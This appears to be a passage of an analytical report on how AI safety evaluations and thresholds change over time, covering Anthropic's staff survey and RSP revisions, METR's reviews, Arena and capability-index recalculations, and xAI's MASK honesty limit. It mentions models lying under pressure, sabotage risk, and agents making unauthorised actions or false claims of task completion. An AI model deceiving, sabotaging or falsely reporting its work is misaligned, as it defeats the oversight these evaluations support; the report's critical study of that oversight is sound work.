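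Eleven of the 16 participants said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said the model could already do the job. Anthropic contacted the last five to clarify their views. Some had given other answers that seemed inconsistent, such as doubting that the model could handle week-long tasks even with human help. According to Anthropic, all five either had an easier or different threshold in mind or became more pessimistic on reflection. The system card reports the original answers, but its summary gives the number of participants who believed the model could become such a replacement as 0 of 16.

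Anthropic had a good reason to question inconsistent answers. But it didn't contact the 11 people who had given the convenient answer, even though some of them may have been thinking of a harder threshold. The follow-up could therefore only reduce the number of worrying answers.

Anthropic had not decided in advance how many worrying answers would be too many. It said it expected a model past the threshold to receive "many affirmative responses" across most or all fields of its work, which leaves it unclear whether five out of 16 would have qualified.

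Anthropic had also changed whom it surveyed. Earlier surveys had focused on the heaviest users of its models, while this one deliberately included staff in more general roles. Anthropic argued that heavy users may have work that is unusually easy to automate, but it acknowledged that people need substantial experience with a model to judge it well. Either group could be the better choice, but a drop in worrying answers between surveys of different groups could come from the change in respondents, just as a drop in jailbreak scores can come from a new judge.

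METR (2026) reviewed how Anthropic used this survey in its February 2026 Risk Report. Anthropic wrote in the report that "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined." While corresponding with Anthropic, METR learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. Anthropic thought this person "was clearly answering something different" at first. METR objected that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one. It suggested that a more accurate summary would be that one participant had not directly answered and the other 15 had put the chance below 50% after follow-up.

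The "below 50%" threshold is a weakness. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) points out that the lowest-risk answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Someone who thought the chance was 45% would have ticked the same box as someone who thought it was 1%. Sixteen people who all believed the chance was 45% would have produced a unanimous rule-out, though few readers would find a 45% chance reassuring.

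METR also thought the wording could push staff towards reassuring answers. Staff read at the start that the survey was one of the main inputs for ruling the threshold in or out, and the key question appeared under a heading about capabilities "we don't expect to see". People might also feel more pressure to give a low-risk answer in a conversation than on a form. METR saw only summaries of the follow-up conversations, but found no reason in them to think the pressure had been strong. It was more concerned about whether staff could answer accurately, because its own experiments had made it sceptical of people's estimates of how AI affects their work.

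Another objection is that even a perfect survey showing that a model can't fully replace researchers would not rule out the danger that concerned Anthropic. Such a model could still greatly speed up AI progress if it ran and analysed all the experiments while people chose the direction.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. It based this on its own tests and on months of public use without credible reports that the model had automated an important field of research. METR said it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in Anthropic's report. Public use supported the conclusion in May, but Anthropic did not have that evidence when it released the model in February.

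Anthropic had been fairly open about its doubts. In the system card, it called the case for ruling out the threshold "more tenuous than for any previous model", and it also published a report on the model's sabotage risk. Its framework called for such a report once a model crossed the threshold, so the survey affected Anthropic's precautions less than "0 of 16" might suggest.

METR published two versions of its review in May 2026. In the first, it assessed the Risk Report as it stood. In the second, it assumed that Anthropic would clarify that one respondent never directly answered, and would describe the software improvements as "modest", as the survey had. METR therefore dropped its objections to how Anthropic had presented the survey from the second version, but kept those about the survey's design. It advised readers to use the first version and promised another review if Anthropic's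 actual changes affected its opinions. The expected correction would not change the verdict on Opus 4.6, but readers would no longer think that all 16 people had given the same answer.

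## Leaderboards and indexes that recompute old scores

A model's rating can change even if its answers stay the same and nobody regrades them. Many leaderboards rate models against each other, so the operator recalculates every rating when new results arrive.

### Ratings from head-to-head votes

Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, shows users two anonymous answers to their prompt and asks which is better. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) describes how the platform turns these votes into a ranking using the Bradley-Terry model, a standard method for rating players from wins and losses. On the usual scale, the chance that model i beats model j is:

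P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rⱼ − Rᵢ)/400))

R is a model's rating, and a model with a 100-point lead wins 64% of the time. Because the formula uses only differences between ratings, Arena has to fix one model's rating to set the scale. According to *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model* (2025), Arena fixed Mixtral 8x7B at 1,114. The software then finds the ratings that best fit all the votes at once.

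Suppose model A has a fixed rating of 1,000 and model B beats it in 64 of 100 battles. Then a new model, C, fights 100 battles against each of them.

| Results | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| B beats A 64–36 | 1,000 | 1,100 | – |
| C also beats A 64–36, but loses to B 36–64 | 1,000 | 1,134 | 1,067 |
| C also beats A 64–36, and beats B 64–36 | 1,000 | 1,067 | 1,134 |

B's record against A is the same in every row. If B beats C, the battles with C suggest that B is 200 points better than A, while the direct battles suggest 100, so the fitted gap falls between the two. B can therefore gain 34 points or lose 33 because of a model that didn't exist when B was first rated.

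### Style control

In August 2024, LMSYS (2024), the research group that then ran Chatbot Arena, published an alternative ranking that adjusts for how answers look. *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, by Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, describes four features added to the rating model: an answer's length and its numbers of headings, bold passages and lists. The length feature is the difference between the two answers' lengths divided by their sum. The software uses the votes to estimate how much each feature helps an answer win, and excludes that advantage from the language model's score.

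In the example, suppose B's answers are three times as long as A's, and other battles show that this difference in length adds 60 points to a model's lead. Adjusting for length then cuts B's lead from 100 points to 40, so its rating falls from 1,100 to 1,040 with no new votes.

Adjusting for length and formatting pushed GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. On hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first. Length had a much larger effect than formatting.

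This change was retroactive and informed by the results. Li and colleagues open by asking why GPT-4o-mini ranked so high and Claude so low, so they knew which results looked odd before they adjusted them. However, they published both rankings with the data and code, so readers could check the effect. They also acknowledged that length and quality can go together. For example, a worked explanation can make an answer longer and better, and the adjustment may then take away credit the model deserves.

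Style control later became the default for text, but Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that the search leaderboard went back to ordinary ratings in August 2025 because style had different effects there. LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena* lists the style-controlled text ranking as the default view in October 2026. A headline rating from early 2024 and one from 2026 are therefore based on different criteria. The choice of features to adjust for could also matter for safety. Li and colleagues mention words associated with refusals as a possible feature, and if users tend to vote against refusals, adjusting for those words would move cautious models up.

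### Other changes to Arena's ratings

In July 2025, Arena strengthened its filters, which removed about 10% of votes for repeating common prompts and under 4% for trying to reveal a model's identity. It also began giving less weight to battles between models that appear often, which widened the confidence intervals and produced more ties. In October 2025, it narrowed its definition of a coding prompt and applied the new definition to old votes. In May 2026, it began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had converted into battles, and started adding earlier votes of this kind, going back to March.

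Each change has a reasonable explanation, but a small change can alter a rank. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* shows that removing a few influential votes can change which models rank highest.

Arena also rates models on how they behave during longer tasks. Until September 2026, its "steerability" score measured only whether a model fixed a mistake right after a user corrected it. Suppose one model makes 100 mistakes in 1,000 turns and fixes 80 when corrected, while another makes ten in 1,000 and fixes seven. The first would have scored 80% and the second 70%, even though the second got 99% of its turns right without help. Arena now counts every turn it can judge, and promised to publish recalculated scores for earlier models. This change was also result-informed, because Arena knew that the old score failed to credit the newest models for needing fewer corrections. But the old score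 had the same kind of fault as VLA-Arena's penalty for success.

In October 2026, Arena launched an Alignment Index that tracks unauthorised actions, false attribution and deceptive claims to have completed a task. A developer could easily cite a good ranking on it as evidence of safety, and a similar redefinition of the index could then change that evidence.

Removing a model can also affect the rankings of the models that remain. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that Arena had almost stopped using 205 of 243 public models in battles without announcing it, while its code listed only 47 as retired. They also simulated battles among four models as the mix of prompts shifted from one type to another. Model B beat model D 90% of the time on the first type but only 20% on the second. When they removed D halfway through, B kept its early wins and avoided the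 later losses, so it ended with a higher rank than it deserved.

### Choosing which result to publish

The main complaint in *The Leaderboard Illusion* is about private testing, in which developers could enter several unreleased versions of a model under false names, see their ratings, and release only the one they preferred. Singh and colleagues counted 27 private versions from Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, ten from Google between January and March 2025, and none from academic laboratories. Several of the researchers disclosed that they worked for Cohere, a competing developer.

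Suppose a developer enters N equally good versions. Each rating is partly luck, so the highest will on average exceed the true rating:

E[max(R₁, …, R_N)] > E[Rᵢ]

Singh and colleagues tested this by entering the same Cohere model twice. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models between them. LMArena objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the confidence intervals overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. That is true, but a developer that can publish the higher score benefits from this noise. An interval of about ±21 points implies a standard deviation of about 11, and with that much noise the best of 27 identical models would score about 22 points too high on average.

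The size of the effect in practice is less clear. The paper gives a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one summary, but about 50 points from 20 versions in its fuller account of the simulation. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical reply from Arena's side, argues that the simulated gain depends entirely on how much variation the researchers assumed. LMArena estimates a gain of 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which shrinks towards zero as new votes arrive.

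LMArena also argues that any larger gain must come from real improvements to the model, and that it is useful to help developers find their best version. But a version can be better at winning votes without being better at much else. When Singh and colleagues trained a model on increasing amounts of Arena data, its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, while its score on the knowledge test MMLU fell slightly. LMArena replied that ArenaHard uses an AI judge and only 500 prompts, so the result doesn't show how much the same training would help on the real leaderboard.

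Choosing which results to report does not change the criterion, since the same voters and formula apply to every version, but it gives the developer several chances at a favourable verdict. In the earlier 20-task hacking test example, a developer that tests five equally dangerous versions and reports only the lowest score runs the same 49% risk of a wrong pass as one that tests a single model five times and requires only one pass. A complete record of changes to the criterion would not show how many versions the developer tried.

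### Arena's new rules

Arena had already faced criticism over Llama 4 in April 2025. Arena said that Meta should have made clear that the version it entered was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Arena published more than 2,000 of that version's battles, added the public version to the leaderboard and promised to update its policies.

After *The Leaderboard Illusion*, LMArena proposed marking a score as provisional if the developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel, until the released model collected another 2,000 votes. In September 2025 it introduced a broader rule, which marks any anonymously tested model's score as "preliminary" until the model has enough new votes. The new votes gradually reduce the effect of luck. If the first 2,000 votes put a model 12 points too high and LMArena pools them equally with 2,000 new ones, the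 rating is still about six points too high. It takes 18,000 new votes to bring the error down to about one point.

Arena's policy, as updated in April 2026, also requires developers to confirm in writing that a model with an early published score is identical to the one they will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model pending a retest. This rule would have covered the Llama 4 case. But Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* still lets developers test several versions and see the results privately. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every score and to limit private testing to, for example, three versions at once. Willison objected that without the hidden scores, the public also loses information about how reliably a company builds good models.

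### Indexes that combine many tests

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from many benchmarks, even though few models have taken all of them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out the method, which estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α describes how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. A model gets more credit for scoring 50% on a hard benchmark than on an easy one. But while few models do well on a new benchmark, the estimate of its difficulty is uncertain and probably too high. When stronger models are tested on it, that estimate can change, and so can the estimated ability of every model tested on it earlier.

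New test results can also change the index's scale. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), the index fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Suppose the fit gives them abilities of 1 and 3, so that one unit of ability is worth ten points. An old model with an ability of 0 gets 120, and a new one with an ability of 4 gets 160. Then new test results raise the estimate for GPT-5 to 3.5. Its score stays fixed at 150, so a unit is now worth only eight points. The old model rises to 122 and the new one falls to 154. The gap between them shrinks from 40 points to 32, although nobody has retested either model. Real revisions may be much smaller, but Anthropic has used a capability index to judge whether AI progress is accelerating, and that judgement depends on changes in slope.

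The index also uses each model's best score on a benchmark across different settings, such as the time allowed for reasoning. Rerunning an old model with different settings can therefore raise its score but not lower it. This errs on the side of caution for a rule-out claim, but models that people have tested more often get more chances at a high score.

The Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis is a weighted average of test scores, so changes to it are easier to follow. The company released nine versions between January and November 2026, four of them in September. None of the nine tests in the November version was in the January version in the same form. VentureBeat reported that the top scores fell from 73 to 50 or below with the move to version 4.0 in January. The models were no worse, but the company had replaced tests that had become too easy.

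Smaller updates can also change scores. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that new grading models in August slightly raised scores but left the ranking largely unchanged. In September, the company raised the time limit for programs on one coding test from 60 to 300 seconds and re-scored the results, because it had been marking slow but correct code as wrong. In November, it regraded all models on a physics test after the test's creators improved the grading.

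Artificial Analysis scores AA-Briefcase, a test of office work that makes up 15% of the index, using ratings from head-to-head comparisons. It freezes each model's rating when it adds the model, so new opponents can't change old scores the way they can on Arena. But models added months apart may have ratings based on different sets of opponents. The index converts these ratings by subtracting 500 and dividing by 2,000, so an error of 100 rating points would shift the overall score by only 0.75 points.

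### Safety arguments that cite a rank, gap or trend

A developer might argue that releasing a model adds little danger because ten better models are already available. That argument relies on the model's leaderboard rank, which can change when the operator filters votes, adjusts for style or retires a competing model. More fundamentally, a relative rating cannot show that a model is below a danger threshold, because every model on the leaderboard could be above it.

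An argument that one model is well behind another relies on the gap between their scores. On Arena, changing the reference model's fixed rating leaves gaps the same, because every rating moves by the same amount. Style control or new opponents can change them. In the Epoch example, the new model's lead over GPT-5 fell from ten points to four. Subtracting one Artificial Analysis score from another makes even less sense if they come from versions of the index with different tests.

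Recomputing old scores can also distort trends, especially when someone joins old published values to new ones. It is safer to take every point from a single version of an index and then repeat the calculation with another index. *Frontier Lag*, an audit of how academic papers test and describe AI, did this when measuring the gap in ability between the models in those papers and the best models. It used a frozen copy of Epoch's data from April 2026 and published the individual benchmark scores behind it. When it substituted the Artificial Analysis index, which was possible for 55% of the 18,574 papers, the results for its first two hypotheses kept the same direction.

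An archived snapshot preserves what a reader would have seen when someone made a claim. Arena publishes a dataset of its past leaderboards, including versions with and without style control for some categories. A reader can use a table of past ratings to check whether a model ranked third in June, but needs the individual votes, or the separate test scores for an index, to check whether it would still have ranked third under another formula.

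### Grades for companies

Similar problems affect ratings of companies' safety practices. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, asks a panel of experts to grade AI companies in six areas. Its *AI Safety Index* (2025) used 35 indicators. The *AI Safety Index* (2026) kept all of these and added two under "Current Harms", on major safety incidents and military use. One new expert also joined the panel.

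OpenAI's grade fell from C+ to C between the two editions, but its score fell only from 2.31 to 2.28, crossing the boundary at 2.3. The new indicators don't appear to explain the drop. OpenAI's grade for Current Harms rose from C− to C, so its average across the other five areas must have fallen by more than the overall score did. That decline could reflect worse practices, newer evidence or a stricter panel.

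Meta rose from sixth place to fourth in the 2026 edition. Its score improved from 1.10 to 1.32, but it would have placed fourth even with its old score, because xAI and Z.ai both fell below 1.

The institute presents these grades as a trend and says it keeps the indicators largely stable for this purpose. But readers can't calculate what the 2026 grades would have been under the old indicators, because there are no separate indicator scores to remove. The experts give one grade for each area and decide for themselves how much each indicator counts. To make the two editions comparable, the institute would have had to ask the same experts to grade Current Harms twice, with and without the new indicators.

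## Changes to capability thresholds

Anthropic has rewritten one of its capability thresholds in five of the eight revisions of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The threshold covers AI that can do AI research or greatly speed it up. Anthropic worries that such AI could make every other danger develop very quickly. The threshold is a written description, so models can't be re-scored against it, but we can ask whether each of Anthropic's verdicts would have been the same under the other wordings.

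| Version | What would cross the threshold |
| --- | --- |
| 1.0 (September 2023) | A model succeeds at more than half of a class of tasks that could lead to autonomous replication |
| 2.0 (October 2024) | A model can do all the work of an entry-level researcher, or a year brings as much progress as two average years between 2018 and early 2024 |
| 2.1 (March 2025) | The same two conditions, now separate levels with their own safeguards |
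| 3.0 (February 2026) | AI can "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year" |
| 3.1 (April 2026) | As before, but progress means aggregate AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity |
| 3.4 (July 2026) | Models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or overall progress doubles, plausibly because of AI, and seems likely to accelerate further |

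Anthropic still listed version 3.4 as the current one on 2 December 2026.

### From replication to research

The first version had no threshold for AI research. Its closest equivalent was a threshold for autonomous replication, the ability of a model to copy itself and keep running without human help. A model would need stronger safeguards if it succeeded at more than 50% of a class of preparatory tasks that would each take an expert two to eight hours.

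Readers disagreed about what this seemingly precise limit meant. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a post about the 2024 revision, had accused Anthropic of misrepresenting the limit as a warning line when it tested Claude 3 Opus. The author withdrew the accusation after a commenter pointed out that the five tasks in the policy's appendix were only examples of the class, so Anthropic could set a separate warning line on them. The commenter still thought that five tasks gave a poor warning. A model able to do 60% of the tasks in the class would pass two or fewer of five about 32% of the time, although allowing ten attempts at each task may have made the test more cautious.

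In October 2024, Anthropic acknowledged that it had replaced the policy's placeholder tasks with new ones in its latest tests without amending the policy. It thought the new tasks gave better evidence and that the old text was unclear about whether the change required an amendment.

Version 2.0 then turned the replication threshold into a checkpoint. Reaching it would lead to more testing and earlier preparation of stronger safeguards, but would no longer automatically require those safeguards. Anthropic explained that it had set the original threshold while still working out the threat, and no longer thought those abilities called for such safeguards. The change loosened the policy, but it did not exempt any existing Anthropic model from safeguards, because none had crossed the old threshold.

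The same version introduced the AI research threshold and stopped specifying the tests in advance. Anthropic would instead argue that each model was far enough from the threshold. It said its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand.

### What it means to double progress

Anthropic measures progress as multiplication. Effective compute is the computing power a developer would need to build an equally capable model with older methods, so it grows when the developer buys more chips and also when it finds better algorithms. If a normal year multiplies effective compute by S, a year at k times the normal pace multiplies it by:

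S^k

In version 3.4's example, computing power grows threefold in a year and better algorithms add another factor of three, so S is 9. Two years at that pace give 9 × 9 = 81, so a developer that reaches 81× in one year has doubled its rate of progress. A developer that reaches 18× in one year has progressed at only about 1.3 times the normal pace.

Version 2.0 used larger numbers. Anthropic estimated that effective compute had grown 35× a year between 2018 and 2024, with 4.2× from computing power, 2.8× from algorithms and 3× from improvements after the main training. The threshold was two years of this growth in one year, which Anthropic gave as roughly 1,000×, although 35² is 1,225. The 3× was an informal estimate. An estimate of 2× would have lowered the normal pace to about 24× a year and the threshold to about 550×.

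Doubling the pace of AI progress takes much more than doubling researchers' output. If computing power keeps growing threefold a year, algorithms have to contribute 27× a year instead of 3×, which means improving three times as fast. Researchers also need computing power for their experiments. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, assumes that labour and experiments matter about equally, so researchers have to speed up by the square of the speed-up in algorithms, or ninefold here. Because faster researchers also use up the easy ideas sooner, Cotra roughly estimates that Anthropic would need a tenfold speed-up today.

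Under the same simple assumptions, AI that doubled researchers' productivity would make algorithms improve 1.4 times as fast (√2). Effective compute would grow about 14× a year instead of 9×, and overall progress would be only 21% faster. A reader of version 3.0 could have thought that this crossed the threshold, since Anthropic conceded that "doubling the rate of progress" could refer to either researchers' productivity or overall progress. Version 3.1 ruled out the productivity reading. Anthropic announced that the edit did not significantly change the policy's substance, but wrote in the changelog that it made "some substantive changes" to reflect the original intent. Anthropic may have been sincere in both statements, but for anyone who had adopted the productivity reading, the required speed-up in research work rose from twofold to roughly tenfold.

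Version 3.4 also settled whether the threshold covers AI that only offsets a slowdown. Suppose good ideas are running out and progress would have slowed from 9× a year to 3×, but AI keeps it at 9×. AI has doubled the rate of progress (on a log scale) compared with what it would have been, but the overall pace hasn't changed. Anthropic decided that this does not count, because it wants the threshold to catch the start of recursive self-improvement, a loop in which AI helps to build better AI, which then speeds up research further. A steady pace is poor evidence of such a loop, so the exclusion makes sense for that purpose. But AI would already account for half of the company's progress, and its staff might have trouble following the work, which could be dangerous even without acceleration.

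This revision took effect on 8 July 2026, a week before the cut-off date for Anthropic's August Risk Report. It was formally prospective, but the people who wrote it must have had a good idea of how the models in that report were performing.

### The verdicts under other wordings

| Anthropic's verdict | Wording in force | Likely result under another wording |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 4.6 had not crossed (February 2026) | Replaces an entry-level researcher | Over the replication limit in 1.0, but under 3.4 |
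| Mythos Preview had not crossed (April 2026) | Doubled aggregate progress (3.1) | Hard to rule out under the entry-level test |
| The models of July 2026 had not crossed (August 2026) | 3.4 | Hard to rule out under the entry-level test, and close to the figure in 2.0 |
| Mythos 5.2 had not crossed, but Anthropic's expected progress had (November 2026) | 3.4 | Also over if the comparison is with 2018–2024 |

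The assessment of Opus 4.6 depended heavily on how the threshold was worded. The model's estimated time horizon was about 12 hours. The tasks in version 1.0 take two to eight hours, so if they were similar to METR's, the model would probably have passed more than half of them. Under the entry-level test, Anthropic needed a staff survey and follow-up conversations to conclude that the model fell short. Under version 3.4, the model would have had to replace Anthropic's whole research staff or help double the pace of progress, and nobody seems to have thought it could.

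Anthropic removed the entry-level test two weeks after saying that it was becoming difficult to confidently rule out that a model had met it. Version 3.0 was a complete rewrite, so Anthropic did not single out this test, and the company had already begun publishing the risk analysis that meeting the test would have required. Even so, the change meant that Anthropic no longer had to decide whether its next model met the test.

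Mythos Preview was a much bigger jump. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August report, Zvi Mowshowitz notes that the Mythos models were several months ahead of the earlier trend on Anthropic's capability index, and that Anthropic did not think AI had caused the jump. Under version 3.4, a doubling counts only if AI is plausibly responsible for a substantial part of it. The numerical test in version 2.0 measured only the amount of progress, so a jump caused by people could also have met it.

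However, a jump of several months may not count as a doubling, depending on the period over which it is measured. If a model is four months ahead of the trend at the end of a year, Anthropic has made 16 months' progress in 12, or 1.3 times the normal pace. Measured over only the last three months, the same jump is seven months' progress in three, or 2.3 times the normal pace. Version 3.4 compares progress with the fastest earlier pace sustained over at least three model generations, but doesn't specify how long the new pace has to last.

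### The August verdict

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers models as of 15 July, including an unreleased one called Model 2. Anthropic judged that it had not crossed the threshold in either of the two possible ways.

To test for the first, replacing all its researchers, Anthropic used CoBench, in which models look for the root causes of problems that its staff have already solved. According to Mowshowitz, Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, Mythos 5 scored 50.3% and Model 2 scored 62.8%, while Anthropic thought a model that could fully replace its researchers would score about 85%. But Anthropic had removed the problems that Mythos Preview solved reliably. If those made up half of the original set and Model 2 could solve them all, Model 2 would have scored about 81% on the full set. How close Model 2 is to the threshold therefore depends on whether Anthropic chose 85% for the filtered test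 or the full one.

In addition to CoBench, the evidence includes the views of Anthropic's researchers, who thought the models could not replace them, especially the senior staff. Mowshowitz agrees with them, but notes that a substantial number of engineers thought it might be possible to fully replace junior employees within several months. A similar question had decided the case of Opus 4.6, so Anthropic would have found it hard to say that these models were below the old entry-level threshold.

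For the second, doubled progress, the public report put the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version as less reassuring. The private report's central estimate was just under 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators, and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

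In version 3.4's example, 1.97 corresponds to 76× a year instead of 81×, a difference too small for anyone to detect when measuring AI progress. Raising version 2.0's 35× baseline to the power of 1.97 gives about 1,100×, which is above the threshold of roughly 1,000× but below 35², or 1,225×. Whether 1.97 meets the threshold could therefore depend on Anthropic's rounding of 1,225× to roughly 1,000× in 2024.

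METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but finds it plausible that they had crossed the threshold. Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it. The public verdict alone did not show how close the decision was.

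Anthropic also called a doubling of the normal pace of progress a potential early warning of the real danger, which it described as growth in effective compute of between 1,000 and ten billion times within a year. The warning would come at 81×, well before that range, with version 3.4's illustrative figures, but at about 1,000×, where the range begins, with version 2.0's. Whether the threshold gives early warning therefore depends on how fast progress normally is.

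### Trends in place of tests

A threshold based on the pace of progress needs a trend, and Anthropic's main public trend comes from its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic's estimates of the acceleration rose during the autumn. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites a figure of at least 1.5 from the Opus 5.5 system card and about 1.7 from a later system card for a Haiku model.

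In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gave the first detailed outside account. Most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. AP (2026) reported this as "around twice as quickly as it was a year ago", but the team would not have been surprised if the factor were 1.3 or 3. With a normal pace of 9× a year, those factors correspond to improvements of 17× and 729× a year.

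The index gave a factor of 1.9, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa points out that this interval covers only uncertainty in the models' scores. When METR changed its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, the factor ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. An estimate this uncertain can't show on its own whether Anthropic is above or below a threshold of 2.

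Whether the pace of progress appears to have changed also depends on which models are included. With public models alone, one could argue that Mythos was a single jump and that the pace had otherwise stayed the same. Including newer, unreleased models made a lasting change look more likely. But a company may build an internal model for a narrow purpose, and a general index can understate its abilities. Model 2 had a large lead on CoBench but was only 1.5 points ahead on the index, which Mowshowitz estimates is about a month's progress. Without the internal scores, outsiders can't check either effect.

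The choice of baseline can also determine whether a threshold is met. METR noted that Anthropic had a relatively slow period before late 2025, which makes the later speed-up look larger. Version 3.4 requires a comparison with the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much. If that pace was 20% above METR's baseline, a speed-up factor of 1.9 would fall to about 1.6. Comparing with 2018–2024, as version 3.0 did, would probably make the speed-up look larger instead. METR's time horizons have grown about 1.5 times as fast since 2023 as over the whole period since 2019. If Anthropic's capabilities followed a similar pattern, a pace twice the recent one would be about three times the older one.

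The cause of the acceleration is even harder to establish. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and subjectively estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of the increase by October 2026. It thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff had no consensus, and the company redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In informal polls, staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR gave the polls little weight, but under the productivity reading of version 3.0, even a quarter of that speed-up would have crossed the threshold.

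### How Anthropic came to declare the threshold met

The day after METR published its findings, Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, wrote that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already. Zinner recounts how Anthropic was changing its share prospectus at the same time. On 26 October, the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November, it admitted that this had happened before and said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it declared the threshold met and removed the statement that none of its current models had exceeded it.

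The system card for Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, doesn't contradict this, partly because the condition about doubled progress applies to a series of models, so no single model can meet it. A system card is therefore a poor place to report whether a company has met the condition.

Version 2.0 of the policy had already allowed for progress that Anthropic "observed or projected", so Anthropic could base its decision on future models without changing the policy. A good argument for counting forecasts is that benchmark trends show an acceleration months after the research behind it, so a company that waits for proof will always act late. But Anthropic did not say which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected or when, and its redactions covered forecasts that METR had seen. Outsiders have no figure to examine for the November verdict, as they did with the 1.97 in the August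 one.

### Novel chemical and biological weapons

Anthropic has a lower threshold for models that help people with basic technical training make known weapons, and a higher one for novel weapons. It first added a higher threshold in March 2025, for models that could "substantially uplift the development capabilities of moderately resourced state programs". Since May 2026, the higher threshold has applied to models that can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise that is currently the primary ...".

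The newer test is based on a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities. The model crosses the threshold if it lets this team design and deploy a weapon at least as harmful as COVID-19 without recruiting one of the perhaps few hundred leading specialists it would otherwise need. The baseline is a world where people have only the best AI models of 2023, so the threshold does not rise as better models become ordinary tools.

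A verdict under the 2025 threshold can't be substituted for one under the 2026 threshold, or vice versa. A model that halved the time a state weapons programme needs, but only because the programme already employed the right specialists, would cross the 2025 threshold by providing substantial uplift. It would not cross the 2026 threshold because it would not replace any specialist. A model that replaced the missing specialist for a well-funded private group, but added little to a state programme that already had several, would cross the 2026 threshold but perhaps not the 2025 one. The 2025 threshold also covered radiological and nuclear weapons, which the 2026 threshold omits.

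If missing expertise is the main barrier, the new wording tracks the threat better, as Anthropic intended, because testing whether a model can replace experts is more relevant than testing whether it is generally helpful. Testers can also compare a model's work with a specialist's. Mowshowitz accepts expert replacement as the primary scenario but worries about considering it alone. A model could speed up testing or production enough to matter without replacing a leading specialist, and Anthropic could then truthfully report that the model was below the threshold.

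### Google DeepMind and xAI

Google DeepMind also has a threshold for AI that substantially accelerates AI progress. An earlier version of its safety framework gave "2x" as an example of such acceleration, but the company later removed it. Although the example was never a strict limit, readers could have cited it if Google DeepMind had announced that its research was moving 2.5 times as fast as before and that this was not substantial. Without it, they would have to argue about what "substantial" means. Removing the example made the threshold less definite but did not necessarily raise it, since the company could also decide that 1.5 times is enough.

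xAI, the company behind the Grok models, has used a number. In its August 2025 framework, it required a dishonesty rate below one in two on MASK, a test of whether models will state things that contradict their own beliefs when a prompt pressures them to. A model that lied in 51% of cases would fail, and nobody could dispute it. But a model that lied in 49% would pass, and few people would call it honest.

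Even an unchanged limit of 50% can become easier to meet in a later version of a framework. The developer might run MASK with an added instruction to be truthful, or use a judge that misses more lies. To compare two verdicts under the same limit, readers would need the questions, instructions and judge used for each.

### Whether a vague threshold can be crossed

Anthropic defends the changes mainly by saying that its thresholds proved ambiguous and hard to turn into tests. It changed the AI research threshold in April and July 2026 after people pointed out cases it had not considered, and it admits in its changelog that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". It also acknowledges that leaving room for judgement has a drawback, because developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment.

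Critics had objected to this flexibility since 2024. In the discussion of *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a member of the advocacy group SaferAI thought version 2.0 was weaker and vaguer than the original. The post's author agreed that the threshold for AI research was much higher, but doubted that the original had been precise. That doubt seems justified, given the confusion over the original's one numerical limit. The author also came to accept that Anthropic would waste resources by committing to specific safeguards before anyone knew which would work best, but thought looser commitments needed outside auditors.

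Mowshowitz expects Anthropic and its competitors to treat their thresholds loosely in both directions. He expects a company to change a threshold or get around it if a model technically crosses it but seems harmless, and to act as if the threshold had been crossed if a model is obviously dangerous but technically below it. He accepts that developers must sometimes loosen a rule, since otherwise they would never dare to write a strict one. But he wants them to require much stronger reasons for loosening one when a decision is pending, and to accept some real disadvantages from rules they have come to think are mistaken.

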